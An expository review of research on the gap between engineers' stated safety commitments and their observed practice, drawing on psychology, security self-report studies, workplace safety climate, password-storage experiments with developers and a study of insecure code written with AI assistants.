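# Stated safety commitment and observed safety practice among software and AI engineers

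## What counts as a gap between commitment and practice

In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) asked software developers how much of their working time they spent on tests. The answers averaged about half, but monitoring software inside the developers' programming tools recorded about a quarter.

Such gaps are interesting because a developer could give the higher figure in good faith. Many software and AI engineers think of themselves as careful, and their employers publish policies that promise the same care. AI companies in particular set, apply and check many of their own safety rules. How much an outsider should trust this self-governance depends partly on how well what engineers say about safety predicts what they do. The evidence comes from psychology, software engineering, security and machine learning, which use different vocabularies, so some terms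 need to be defined first.

### Statements, self-images and records

A stated commitment is what a person, team or company says about its safety values or practices, whether in a survey answer, a policy, a pledge or a certificate. A safety-minded self-image is a person's sincere belief that they are careful about safety. Either can exist without the other, as when a contractor signs a safety pledge he doesn't believe, or an engineer thinks she is careful but has never said so. Observed practice is what logs, code, inspections or investigations show that people did.

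In software, safe practice mostly means a few routines. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of the software on a known input and checks that the output is correct. In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it joins the product. Staged deployment means releasing a new version to a small share of users and watching for problems before releasing it to everyone. Organisations also review their own work or let outsiders review it. An audit is a comparison of what an organisation does with a written standard, and a postmortem is a written investigation of a failure.

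Comparing one person's or organization's stated commitment with another's conduct can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a company's policy requires review of every change, and an inspector finds that a third of the changes to one product had no reviewer. That is a gap for the company. It may not be much of a gap for the team, which perhaps never promised anything and never had enough reviewers. The finding is also very weak evidence about whether a given engineer on the team was sincere when she said that review matters to her.

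Argyris and Schön (1996) argue in *Organizational Learning II* that an organisation can know less than its members do, when what they know never enters its decisions, and can persist in a course that all of them think foolhardy. It can also perform better than its members because it has good procedures and a long memory, as in their examples of the army and the telephone company. So a firm may release careless software even when its staff are careful, and good compulsory checks may prevent this even when the staff are quite ordinary.

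The two sides of a comparison must also concern the same activity. A developer who counts clicking through the finished program as testing will report more testing than a tool that registers only automated tests, and neither is wrong. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, covers studies that measured time in different ways. As many of their time measures relied on participants' perceptions as on objective measurement. Some studies timed how long a change took to be approved and others how long it took to enter the product, which is nearly the same but can be later. Readers can usually compare such results only by direction, better or worse, not by size.

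### Four causes

An engineer might say that every change to a payment system gets a full test before release, while the logs record full tests for half of the changes. Even if her definition of a full test matches the one used in the logs, the difference has at least four possible explanations.

An engineer who tests fewer releases than she says may be knowingly overstating the figure. She may have misjudged it honestly, perhaps because she remembers the releases she tested better than the others. She may have meant to test everything but failed to as a deadline approached. Or she may have asked for time to test, and her manager shipped the change over her objection.

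These cases call for different remedies. The prospect of exposure may stop a liar, but someone who believes her own figure needs to see the logs. An engineer who intends to test but doesn't may need more time, or a release system that blocks untested changes. The overruled engineer is already sincere, so she needs the authority to stop a release.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good, can involve lying or honest misjudgement. Psychologists distinguish deliberate impression management, which seeks other people's approval, from self-deceptive enhancement, a sincere but inflated view of oneself. Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding*, examined a 16-item questionnaire that measures both, using answers from 1,887 Swedish inmates, nurses, managers and other workers. "I never try to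 hide my mistakes" is an item for impression management, and "I am a completely rational person" is one for self-deceptive enhancement. The two scores correlated at 0.015, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that people who flatter themselves are no more likely than others to manage their image. However, the study did not analyse engineers separately, and psychologists still dispute whether such scales measure bias or personality, and whether they measure either clearly.

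Anonymity helps distinguish impression management from self-deception. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a paper on survey methods in health research, reports earlier findings that impression management varied with whether answers were public or anonymous, while self-deception did not. An anonymous survey of engineers should therefore remove some of the lying but leave any sincerely held, flattering self-image unchanged.

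Developers can honestly misjudge a tool's effect on their own work by a wide margin, either overestimating or underestimating the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares two trials of AI coding tools. In one, run by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19 percent longer over their tasks when they could use it, a difference of 43 percentage points from what they expected. In the other, freelancers completed a set task 56 percent faster with the assistant GitHub Copilot but estimated their gain at only about 35 percent. METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, and METR (2026) considers its newer data an unreliable guide to the present effect, mainly because more developers now decline to take part if it means working without AI.

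### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, and Donald Schön gave the best-known account of people who act against their professed principles without noticing. Their 1974 book distinguished two "theories of action": a person's espoused theory, which is the answer they give when asked how they would behave in a situation, and their theory-in-use, which governs what they actually do.

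Both kinds of theory have the form of a rule, which Argyris and Schön write as follows: if you intend to produce consequence C in situation S, then do A. The rule depends on values that make C worth having and assumptions that make A seem like a way to achieve it. An engineer's espoused theory might be that she should run all the tests (A) before a release (S) to keep faults away from users (C). Someone who read a year of her logs might infer a different rule, that she should skip the tests (A) when the deadline is near and the change looks small (S) so that she can ship on time (C).

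The observer has to infer that second rule, and more than one may fit the observed behavior. The engineer may skip tests on small changes, or she may skip them only when a build server, a machine that automatically assembles and tests the program, will run them anyway, in which case there is no lapse. Argyris and Schön therefore treat a theory-in-use as a hypothesis that further observation may overturn. The same caution is useful when inferring carelessness from a log file.

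Organisations also have both kinds of theory. On this account, their policy statements and job descriptions quite often contain espoused theories that do not match what goes on, and the mismatch can become undiscussable because raising it would embarrass or threaten someone. Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, describes mixed messages as one way this happens. A manager tells a subordinate to be innovative but careful, acts as though the message were clear, and makes it awkward to point out that it is not. A software equivalent would be an instruction to ship by Friday and take no risks. Argyris also reports that most people in his research were unaware of the discrepancy between their two theories, especially while they were producing it.

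It is unclear how far to trust this last finding. The profile *Chris Argyris*, on the education site infed, notes that Argyris or his associates did the vast bulk of the research on their models. It also reports his claim that just about all his participants worked from the same defensive theory-in-use, which is a lot to conclude from one group's studies. The vocabulary does not depend on that claim. It requires only that a person can sincerely hold one principle and follow another, and whether engineers do so has to be checked in the logs.

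### Overstatement and predictive power

Even if engineers report more care than the records show, their reports may still help predict which engineers do more. Overstatement is the average amount by which reported practice exceeds observed practice, while predictive power is how well statements separate those who do more from those who do less.

Engineers' estimates of their own practice can be too high and still rank the engineers correctly. Suppose three engineers estimate that they spend 40, 50 and 60 percent of their time on testing, but they actually spend 15, 25 and 35 percent. Each overstates by 25 points, so a manager can still find the most diligent tester by picking the highest estimate, and anyone who knows the size of the error can subtract it to get the true figures.

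If the actual figures are reversed, so that the same three engineers spend 35, 25 and 15 percent, the average estimate is still 50 and the average practice still 25, so overstatement is unchanged. But the ranking is useless, because a manager who trusts it will pick the engineer who tests least.

Real data also show that self-reports can be wrong on average and still rank people moderately well, though the largest body of such data concerns phones and social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies that had both self-reports and logs of people's media use, and found a moderate correlation of 0.38 between them. In a related set of 49 comparisons, the average report was too high in 23 and too low in 23, and only three came within 5 percent of the logged average. A researcher who knew the direction of the average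 error therefore could not have inferred how well the reports ranked people. Among the adolescents in *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, reported use was more than double logged use, at about 14 minutes per hour compared with six. Even so, the correlation between people was 0.44, slightly above the pooled figure.

Many safety statements are not estimates at all. An engineer simply says that she takes safety seriously. How much an observer learns from that depends on the likelihood ratio:

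P(claims care | careful) / P(claims care | careless)

The vertical bar means "given that". The top line is the probability that a careful engineer claims to be careful, and the bottom line is the probability that a careless one does. Multiplying the prior odds that the engineer is careful by this ratio gives the updated odds.

If 95 percent of careful engineers and 85 percent of careless ones claim to be careful (the figures are invented), the ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. Among 200 engineers, half of them careful, 95 careful and 85 careless engineers would make the claim. Of those 180 people, 95 are careful, or about 53 percent. Hearing the claim therefore raises an observer's estimate that an engineer is careful from the prior of 50 percent by only about three percentage points.

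All 85 careless engineers who make the claim may believe it. The claim is weak evidence because nearly everyone makes it. Silence would be more informative in this example, because only five of the 20 engineers who don't make the claim are careful. A statement that careless people find hard to make, such as an invitation to inspect the review history of one's last ten changes, would also be more informative. If 60 percent of careful engineers and 20 percent of careless ones would offer that, the ratio is 3, and the same prior rises to 75 percent.

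For *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development*, Amit and Feitelson (2024) asked developers to rate the statement "My code is of high quality". Some 79 percent agreed to some degree, and only 5.6 percent disagreed. Some participants also gave their GitHub profiles, so their answers could be compared with their work. Those who claimed high quality spent more than a third of their work fixing bugs, a larger share than 81 percent of GitHub developers. They seem to have overstated the quality of their code, although the amount of bug fixing surely depends on the project as well as the person.

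Testing whether a claim predicts behavior requires comparing people who make it with people who do not. Amit and Feitelson make this comparison for productivity. Developers who considered themselves productive made 3.14 commits, or saved changes, per working day, while those who did not made 3.34. Commit counts are a crude measure of productivity and the difference is small, but on that measure self-descriptions did not help identify the more productive developers.

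Other self-assessments are more accurate. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports an experiment with programmers who used AI agents or chatbots, in which those who thought they understood their code better also tended to score higher on questions about it. Probably no single figure can describe how reliable engineers' self-reports are. Understanding a program one has just written is narrower than being careful, and a test can measure it within an hour.

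### Kinds of evidence

Every method of observing the gap has blind spots, and researchers can reduce some of them but not eliminate them. In *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (2024), a study of software professionals, interviewers told participants that nobody was judging their answers about security and privacy. The paper still lists faulty recall and social desirability bias among its limitations.

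| Kind of evidence | What it observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | What people say they value and do | Social desirability bias and faulty recall |
| Interview | The reasons and obstacles people describe | The same biases, usually with a small sample |
| Experiment | What people do on a set task | No real users, and seldom real deadlines |
| Activity log | Actions inside the monitored tools | Misses manual tests and work done elsewhere |
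| Code and published documents | What the finished work contains | Misses checks that left no trace |
| Audit | Whether an organisation meets a written standard | Depends on the auditor's scope and independence |
| Postmortem | How one failure came about | Covers failures only, and with hindsight |

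## How well intentions and self-reports predict behaviour

Psychologists have studied how well intentions predict behaviour for decades, mostly outside software. They ask people whether they intend to exercise, eat better or take a medicine, and later check whether they did. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies), covering 422 studies. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that the average correlation between intention and later behaviour in that analysis was 0.53. Intentions therefore accounted for about 28 percent (0.53 squared) of the variance in behaviour.

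By the standards of psychology, 0.53 is a strong result. Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, perceived risk or personality do. But seeing oneself as safety-minded is more like holding an attitude than intending to run the full tests before Friday's release, so 0.53 is probably closer to the upper limit for how well it predicts behaviour than to a typical value.

### What a correlation of 0.53 looks like

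Imagine 2,000 people, half with a strong intention to do something and half with a weak one, and suppose that half of the 2,000 go on to do it. If the correlation is r, the share of strong intenders who act is 0.5 + r/2, and the share of weak intenders who act is 0.5 − r/2. With r = 0.53 the people divide like this:

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Strong intention | 765 | 235 |
| Weak intention | 235 | 765 |

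About 76 percent of those with strong intentions act on them, compared with 24 percent of those with weak intentions. Someone who predicted each person's behaviour from their intention would be right about three times in four.

This display treats intention and behaviour as yes-or-no. If both vary by degree along bell curves and each is split at its midpoint, the same correlation of 0.53 gives a smaller gap, with 68 percent of people in the upper half on intention also in the upper half on behaviour, compared with 32 percent of those in the lower half on intention.

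The assumption of an even split matters more, because engineers are unlikely to divide evenly on whether they intend to be careful. Suppose that 90 of 100 engineers intend to test a change fully and 50 actually do. The correlation between intention and behaviour is highest if all 50 had intended to test, and even then it is only 0.33. In that case, knowing that an engineer intends to test fully raises the estimated chance that she will from 50 to 56 percent.

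Sheeran found that most of the mismatch between intention and behaviour came from "inclined abstainers", people who intend to act but don't. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

### What happens when intentions change

A company cannot tell from a correlation between intention and behaviour what it would gain by persuading its engineers to care more. For example, people who intend to exercise have often exercised before, and may have more free time than others. Past exercise or free time could produce both the intention and the exercise.

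Experiments can test whether strengthening intentions changes behaviour by randomly assigning people to a treatment that strengthens their intentions or to a control group. Because assignment is random, a later difference in behaviour that is too large to be luck must come from the treatment. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 such experiments. It measured effects in d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. The treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behaviour by d = 0.36. If both follow bell curves, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the control group but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64 percent.

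The second figure is the causal one, and it roughly agrees with the correlation of 0.53. The experiments shifted intentions by only 0.66 of a standard deviation. If the whole correlation were causal, that shift should change behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35 of a standard deviation, which is almost exactly the change observed. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) converts the experimental effects into correlations of 0.08 to 0.18, against 0.40 to 0.48 in reviews of correlational studies, but this comparison somewhat understates the experimental result because the shift in intentions was limited. The experiments may even slightly overstate the effect of intentions, since a treatment can also change behaviour in other ways, for instance by teaching a skill.

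Based on these figures, a campaign that made engineers more determined to test would increase their testing by a little over half as much as it increased their determination. That gain would be worthwhile, but a manager who surveyed only determination would overestimate the campaign's effect on testing.

Self-reporting may also inflate the correlations. In many of the studies, people reported both what they intended and what they later did, and someone who likes to seem fit may exaggerate both. Conner and Norman cite a review in which intentions, together with people's sense of control over the behaviour, explained 31 percent of the variance in self-reported behaviour but only 20 percent in objectively measured behaviour. In another review, the figures for physical activity were 26 and 12 percent. The lower figures, which correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.35, are the better starting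 point for comparing engineers' statements with their logs.

### Why intentions fail

The simplest reason people fail to act on their intentions is that they forget. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8 percent of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds. When they had to divide their attention, 24 percent forgot. An engineer who puts off a check until after a meeting faces a longer delay and more distraction, although deciding in advance exactly when to do it can make her somewhat less likely to forget.

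Some intentions also require preparation. People who firmly intend to use a condom often fail to make sure they have one. An engineer who firmly intends to test a payment system needs a safe copy to test on, and her intention doesn't help much if nobody has built one by release day.

Competing goals can stop people from acting on an intention without their noticing. In one experiment, subtle prompts about moving fast made participants less likely to act on their intention to drive safely. Many experiments with subtle prompts have failed to replicate, so this one deserves limited weight. However, Conner and Norman report that goal conflict significantly affected how well intentions to exercise predicted exercise in six of nine tests.

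People perform better with specific goals, such as getting an A, than with vague ones, such as doing their best. "Write safe code" is a vague goal, and an engineer can always believe she is meeting it. People also avoid checking their progress, for example by not looking at their bank balance, and Sheeran and Webb attribute this partly to a wish to keep a favourable view of themselves. An engineer who sees herself as safety-minded may have a similar reason not to check how many of her changes were released untested.

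A person may also lack control over the outcome. The difficulty of a goal depends on time, skill and other people's cooperation, and harder goals weaken the link between intention and action. Evidence on people's sense of control is more mixed. Conner and Norman cite 36 tests in which intentions predicted behaviour better when people's sense of control was high (a coefficient of 0.56) than when it was low (0.42). In an older review, only nine of 19 studies found a significant effect. One explanation is that people misjudge how hard a task is, and so misjudge how much control they have.

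Finally, an intention may change before a person acts on it. Across seven studies of physical activity, intention correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions did not. In the even-halves display, a correlation of 0.60 means that 80 percent of people who intend to act do so, compared with 20 percent of those who don't intend to. At 0.27, the figures are about 64 and 36 percent. An engineer's answer in a quiet week may therefore be a poor guide to what she will do in the week of a launch, if the launch changes what she intends.

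### Reports of security habits

Most surveys of engineers ask about present habits rather than future conduct, but people may report even those inaccurately. In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017) surveyed 122 computer users and logged their security behaviour for six weeks. The answers correlated with the logs for relatively few behaviours, mostly ones that required a specific, regular action. The researchers' explanation is that people almost never use a computer for the purpose of security, so much of their security behaviour is not salient enough for them to report accurately.

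Answers that did not correlate with the logs did not predict behaviour. If the researchers' explanation is right, an engineer should report fairly accurately on a command she types before every release, and less accurately on how closely she reads her colleagues' code.

Even an accurate answer can mislead if the question is too narrow. *Understanding Password Choices* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2016) followed 134 people for six weeks and found that they used each password on 1.7 to 3.4 different websites. They tended to reuse their stronger passwords. Someone who truthfully reports having a strong password may be using it for several accounts, all of which would be exposed by one leak.

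Other comparisons are more favourable to self-reports. *Asking for a Friend* (2018) compared survey answers about software updates with 517,932 measurements from real computers. The answers mostly varied systematically with the measured behaviour, but were unreliable when they depended on small details of an update message.

Researchers have also tried to build better questionnaires, such as the Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS), which has 16 questions on passwords, updates, locking devices and general alertness. In *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016) found in three experiments that each group of questions correlated with a matching behaviour. For example, people who scored high on alertness were better at recognising a phishing website.

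However, a real correlation can still be too weak to distinguish between individuals. In *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior*, Sawaya, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed a longer questionnaire, the extended security behavior scale (ESBS), with 20 questions chosen from a pool of 374 pieces of security advice. They then compared how well models using each scale identified the people who followed three security practices. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who follows the practice than to one who doesn't, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

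| Practice | AUC with SeBIS | AUC with ESBS |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping risky browsing in a separate browser or profile | 57% | 66% |
| Clearing the browsing history | 63% | 69% |
| Running a version of macOS that still gets security updates | 51% | 57% |

The longer scale did better each time, but 57 percent is still weak, and even these figures overstate how well the questionnaires predict behaviour, because the models also used age, income and other personal details. Age was the most useful single predictor of both browsing practices. Participants reported separate browsing themselves, although their browsing histories broadly supported what they said.

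The desire to look good does not seem to explain the weak predictions. Sawaya and colleagues gave participants in an earlier stage a standard test of social desirability, and the scores did not correlate with answers to any of the 45 candidate questions. It is more likely that people honestly misjudge their own behaviour, or that the test misses the relevant bias. They also cite earlier work in which SeBIS answers predicted exposure to malicious websites, but much less accurately than records of people's past browsing did.

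All of these participants were computer users, not engineers, and Sawaya and colleagues recruited theirs online in the United States. Engineers know more about computers and test software as part of their job, which should make their self-reports more accurate. But they also have a professional reputation to protect, which may lead them to overstate how careful they are. We can't tell from these user studies which effect is larger.

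### Safety in other workplaces

Factory and construction workers are in one respect a closer comparison, because safety is part of their job and their employers keep records of injuries. Researchers often ask them about safety climate, the staff's shared view of how much their organisation values safety, judged by its policies, procedures and practices. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled studies relating these views to injuries. A negative correlation means that a better climate or attitude goes with fewer injuries.

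| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A group's safety climate and its later injuries | −0.24 |
| A group's earlier injuries and its safety climate | −0.29 |
| A group's view of management's commitment to safety and its later injuries | −0.30 |
| An individual's earlier injuries and view of the safety climate | −0.16 |
| An individual's earlier injuries and personal attitude to safety | −0.09 |

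The measure closest to a safety-minded self-image is individual attitudes, whose correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than one percent of the variance. In four studies of whole groups, personal attitudes predicted as well as climate, with a correlation of −0.29, but those studies covered only 42 cases in total. *Contrasting perceptual, attitudinal and dispositional approaches to accident involvement*, another meta-analysis, also found that workers' perceptions of workplace safety predicted accidents better than their attitudes did, though neither predicted them strongly.

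Injuries predicted a group's later view of its safety climate slightly better than that view predicted later injuries. Workers apparently revise their opinion of an employer after someone gets hurt, so a survey taken after an accident partly reflects their reaction to it. The correlation of −0.24 comes from studies that measured climate before injuries, and it varied so much that there may be no relation in some workplaces. Perceived management commitment was the only aspect of climate that consistently predicted later injuries.

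Injuries are hard to predict from any attitude because they are rare and depend partly on luck. The records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, some because they fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. Underreporting may well be worse in workplaces with a poor safety climate, which would make climate look less important than it is.

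Safety behaviour, such as following procedures or warning a colleague, tracks safety climate more closely than injuries do, as one would expect, because behaviour comes earlier in the causal chain. But in many of the studies the same workers rated the climate and described their own behaviour, so a worker who wanted to look good could inflate both answers. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing climate scores with actual safety behaviour in a manufacturing plant. Changes in the scores did not reliably match changes in behaviour.

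Reviewers of accident prevention, writing on the site Sociology Lens, likewise found only a weak link between measures aimed at individuals and fewer accidents. They suspect that workplace practices outweigh what workers know and believe. If software companies resemble factories in this respect, an outsider would learn more by asking engineers whether their managers delay releases for safety than whether they themselves care about safety.

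### Self-image and moral licensing

Whether a safety-minded self-image makes people more careful may depend on who else knows about it. Sheeran and Webb describe a study in which people who saw exercise as an important part of their identity acted on their intentions to exercise more reliably than others did. In other research, people who intended to do something because it suited an identity they wanted were less likely to do it once others had noticed the intention. They seemed to feel they already had the identity and so had less need to earn it.

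Moral licensing is the related and better-known idea that doing something good makes people feel free to behave worse afterwards. If so, an engineer who has just written a thorough safety plan might feel entitled to skip a test. In the study that introduced the idea, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some participants a chance to select an outstanding applicant who was a woman or a Black man. These participants later expressed stronger preferences for men or white people in a different hiring decision.

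The licensing effect has replicated poorly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated one of the original experiments online with 932 participants. In the ethnicity scenario the effect was close to zero, with d between 0.02 and 0.08. In the gender scenario it was reversed, with d between −0.38 and −0.50, meaning that participants who had shown themselves unprejudiced then expressed weaker preferences for men. Earlier meta-analyses had put the average effect at 0.18 to 0.32. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, lowered the estimates to 0.18 by one method and −0.05 by another.

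Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the mixed record. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared the effect with and without observers. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when others observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. They propose that people behave less morally after a good deed because they have secured their reputation with others. This would explain why an online experiment such as Xiao and colleagues' found no consistent licensing.

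If Rotella and colleagues are right, an engineer who privately thinks of herself as careful does not feel freer to cut corners as a result, but one whose coworkers have just praised her caution might. However, the experiments being compared may differ in more than the presence of an audience, and Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on private motives inconclusive.

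## Experiments that compare what developers say with the code they write

Surveys of exercisers, computer users and factory workers give only indirect evidence of how well programmers' self-image predicts their code. A more direct method is to give programmers a task in which it is easy to make a security mistake, read the code they submit, and ask them what they think of it. Researchers at the University of Bonn did this several times with storing users' passwords, one of the most familiar tasks in web programming.

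A site should never store the passwords themselves, because anyone who steals the database could then log in as any user. The usual protection is salted hashing. The program adds a random value (the salt) to each password and runs the result through a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. It stores only the output and the salt. The salt gives two users with the same password different hashes, so a thief can't look up common passwords in a table prepared in advance.

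### Students and the missing employer

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to program the registration page of a university social network. They told half to store the passwords securely and the other half that the study was about the usability of programming tools. A follow-up in 2018 added 20 more students. Across both studies, none of the 20 students who heard nothing about security stored the passwords securely, although two started to and gave up. Of the 20 told to store them securely, 12 achieved some level of security, all by copying and pasting code.

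Half of the students used Spring, a toolkit with secure password storage built in, and the other half used a toolkit that required them to write it themselves. Among the students who achieved some security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while scores with the other toolkit ranged from 2 to 6. Spring therefore helped students who were already trying to be secure, but not those who never thought of security, since none of the Spring users without security instructions switched the feature on.

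Afterwards, 15 of the 28 students without a secure solution said they would have written one for a real employer. They may have been right, because nobody was going to use the site and they had little reason to protect imaginary users. But they may also have said it to save face, and real companies lose badly stored passwords often enough to cast doubt on the claim.

### Freelancers with a client

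Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this excuse by hiring programmers who thought the job was real. In a pilot, the task involved a university social network, and one freelancer mistook it for homework. The researchers therefore posed as a start-up that had just lost the developer of its sports photo-sharing site, and they set up web pages for it. They randomly assigned 260 Java programmers on Freelancer.com to one of four offers, which either asked for secure password storage or didn't mention it, and promised either €100 or €200, though everyone received €200 in the end. Of the 43 people who submitted working code, the comparison excludes one who suspected a study, leaving 42.

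| Offer | Secure first submission | Insecure first submission |
|---|---|---|
| Security requested, €100 | 5 | 4 |
| Security requested, €200 | 8 | 4 |
| Security not mentioned, €100 | 1 | 10 |
| Security not mentioned, €200 | 3 | 7 |

Of the 21 freelancers who received the request, 13 (62 percent) sent a secure solution at the first attempt, compared with four of the 21 (19 percent) who did not receive it. The odds of a secure solution were about 6.5 times as high with the request, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 37, so we can be much surer that asking helps than of how much it helps.

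Four freelancers succeeded without prompting, compared with none of the students, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A real client therefore seems to have made little difference, and the students' excuse seems a poor description of what programmers generally do. It could still be true of some of the students who gave it, since the freelancers were different people.

The request got many freelancers to do something about security, but often not enough. Five of the 13 in the requested group whose work counted as secure used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. If we require a score of 6 out of 7, the highest anyone reached, only five of 21 freelancers pass with the request and two of 21 without it.

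When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely. Eighteen people received this request, and half answered within about three hours. Twelve of the 18 then hashed the passwords. One called it "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. Another asked for an extra €20.

Low pay may explain some of the omissions. Eleven of 22 freelancers paid the higher rate sent secure code first, compared with six of 20 paid the lower rate. This difference was not statistically significant, but with about ten people per condition the study could detect only large effects. Pay clearly affected whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 people accepted it at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. Freelancers apparently regard security as extra work and, reasonably, expect to be paid more for it,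 but a client who doesn't know to ask for security won't learn that the price excludes it.

In the exit survey, 30 freelancers said that they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had just sent an insecure first submission. Naiakshina and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias and caution against relying on what developers report about secure storage.

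Sixteen of the 17 people whose first submission was secure made the claim, compared with 14 of the 26 whose first submission was insecure. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, so the claim should still raise an observer's confidence a little that the code was secure. This ratio probably overstates the claim's value as evidence, because 13 of the 17 had received an explicit request for security, and everyone answered after finishing the job.

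### Company developers and the artificial task

The Bonn group then varied the people and the setting in further studies, which *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) summarises. In one study they hired freelancers again but told them the task was research, which made no significant difference to the results. In another they asked freelancers to review insecure password code instead of writing any, and found similar effects of prompting.

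The most important addition was a study of developers employed by companies, who knew they were taking part in research. They chose more secure methods than students or freelancers had, but their behaviour still varied when nobody asked for security, and they too did better with Spring. The security of password storage therefore differs between groups of programmers, but asking for security and providing better tools had an effect in every group. A study of freelancers isn't a reliable source for how often engineers at a particular firm store passwords badly.

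Unrealistic stakes do not seem to be the main reason for the insecure code, since the freelancers with a supposedly real client did not do much better than the students, and announcing the research made no difference. But all of these programmers worked alone on a small task. In a company, a colleague reviewing the registration page might notice the plain-text passwords, or programmers might use a standard login system instead of writing their own. The experiments measure what individuals do before anyone checks their work. This is what matters for judging how far a company can rely on individuals, but it is only part of what determines how safe the company's products are.

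### Lack of knowledge and lack of care

Developers may write insecure programs because they don't care about security or because they care but get it wrong. Many of the freelancers' mistakes show ignorance rather than indifference. Eight of the 43 used Base64 to protect the passwords, a way of rewriting data in letters and digits that anyone can reverse. One of them said the result was "very tough to decrypt". Six used encryption that anyone with the key can undo, and almost all of them built the key from the name of the website. Many used the words "hashing" and "encryption" interchangeably.

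*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen: Do specifications lead to securely stored passwords?* (2021) asked developers to explain their methods and found that those who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice. A developer like this can be right that she is careful, in the sense that she means to be, but an employer can learn little about her code from how she sees herself.

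Other programmers knew about good practice but didn't follow it. One student said he knew that passwords should be stored securely, but the task hadn't mentioned it. One freelancer knew that Base64 was the wrong technique and submitted it anyway, even though his instructions asked for security. Ten freelancers said that the client's task description should include security, though some of them had been given a description that did. The 12 people who hashed the passwords after a reminder could presumably have done so the first time.

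Many of these programmers seem to have regarded security as somebody else's decision. This view differs from ignorance or indifference, and programmers who hold it can sincerely believe they are careful if being careful means doing properly whatever the client asks for. It also explains why one sentence in a job description had such a large effect. An employer can correct a misunderstanding about responsibility by asking for security, but programmers who don't know what a salt is would still need to be taught.

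A secure choice is also weak evidence that a developer was motivated by security. In *Schrödinger's Security*, van der Linden, Anthonysamy and colleagues (2020) gave 44 app developers six tasks, such as fixing code, choosing an advertising library and putting together a software licence, and asked them to explain each decision. In the coding task, 43 percent gave a security reason. In most of the other tasks, about half of the developers made the secure choice, but they rarely mentioned security when explaining it.

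A developer may pick the safer library because other people recommend it, and her next choice may be unsafe for the same reason. An observer who sees only the first choice will overestimate how much she cares about security. Even good records of practice are therefore limited evidence of how developers see themselves, although this may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the product is safe.

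### AI assistants and misplaced confidence

AI coding assistants could further weaken the link between confidence and code, because programmers may find it harder to judge a solution they didn't write. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on this, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They recruited 47 people, mostly students, and randomly gave 33 of them access to an assistant that used OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, a model from 2022. For four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, the table shows how many people in each group wrote a secure solution.

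| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, written in C, gave mixed results. On all five tasks, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure, although their answers were generally less secure than the other group's. Within the assisted group, people who wrote secure solutions trusted the assistant less than people who wrote insecure ones. In the file task, the average trust rating was 1.5 among those with secure solutions and 4.0 among those with insecure ones.

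Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each accounts for seven percentage points in the right-hand column. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for programming experience, security classes and student status, the assistant's effect on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Two other early user studies, with 58 and 25 participants, found little or no harm to security, and the smaller one found some benefit on a harder problem.

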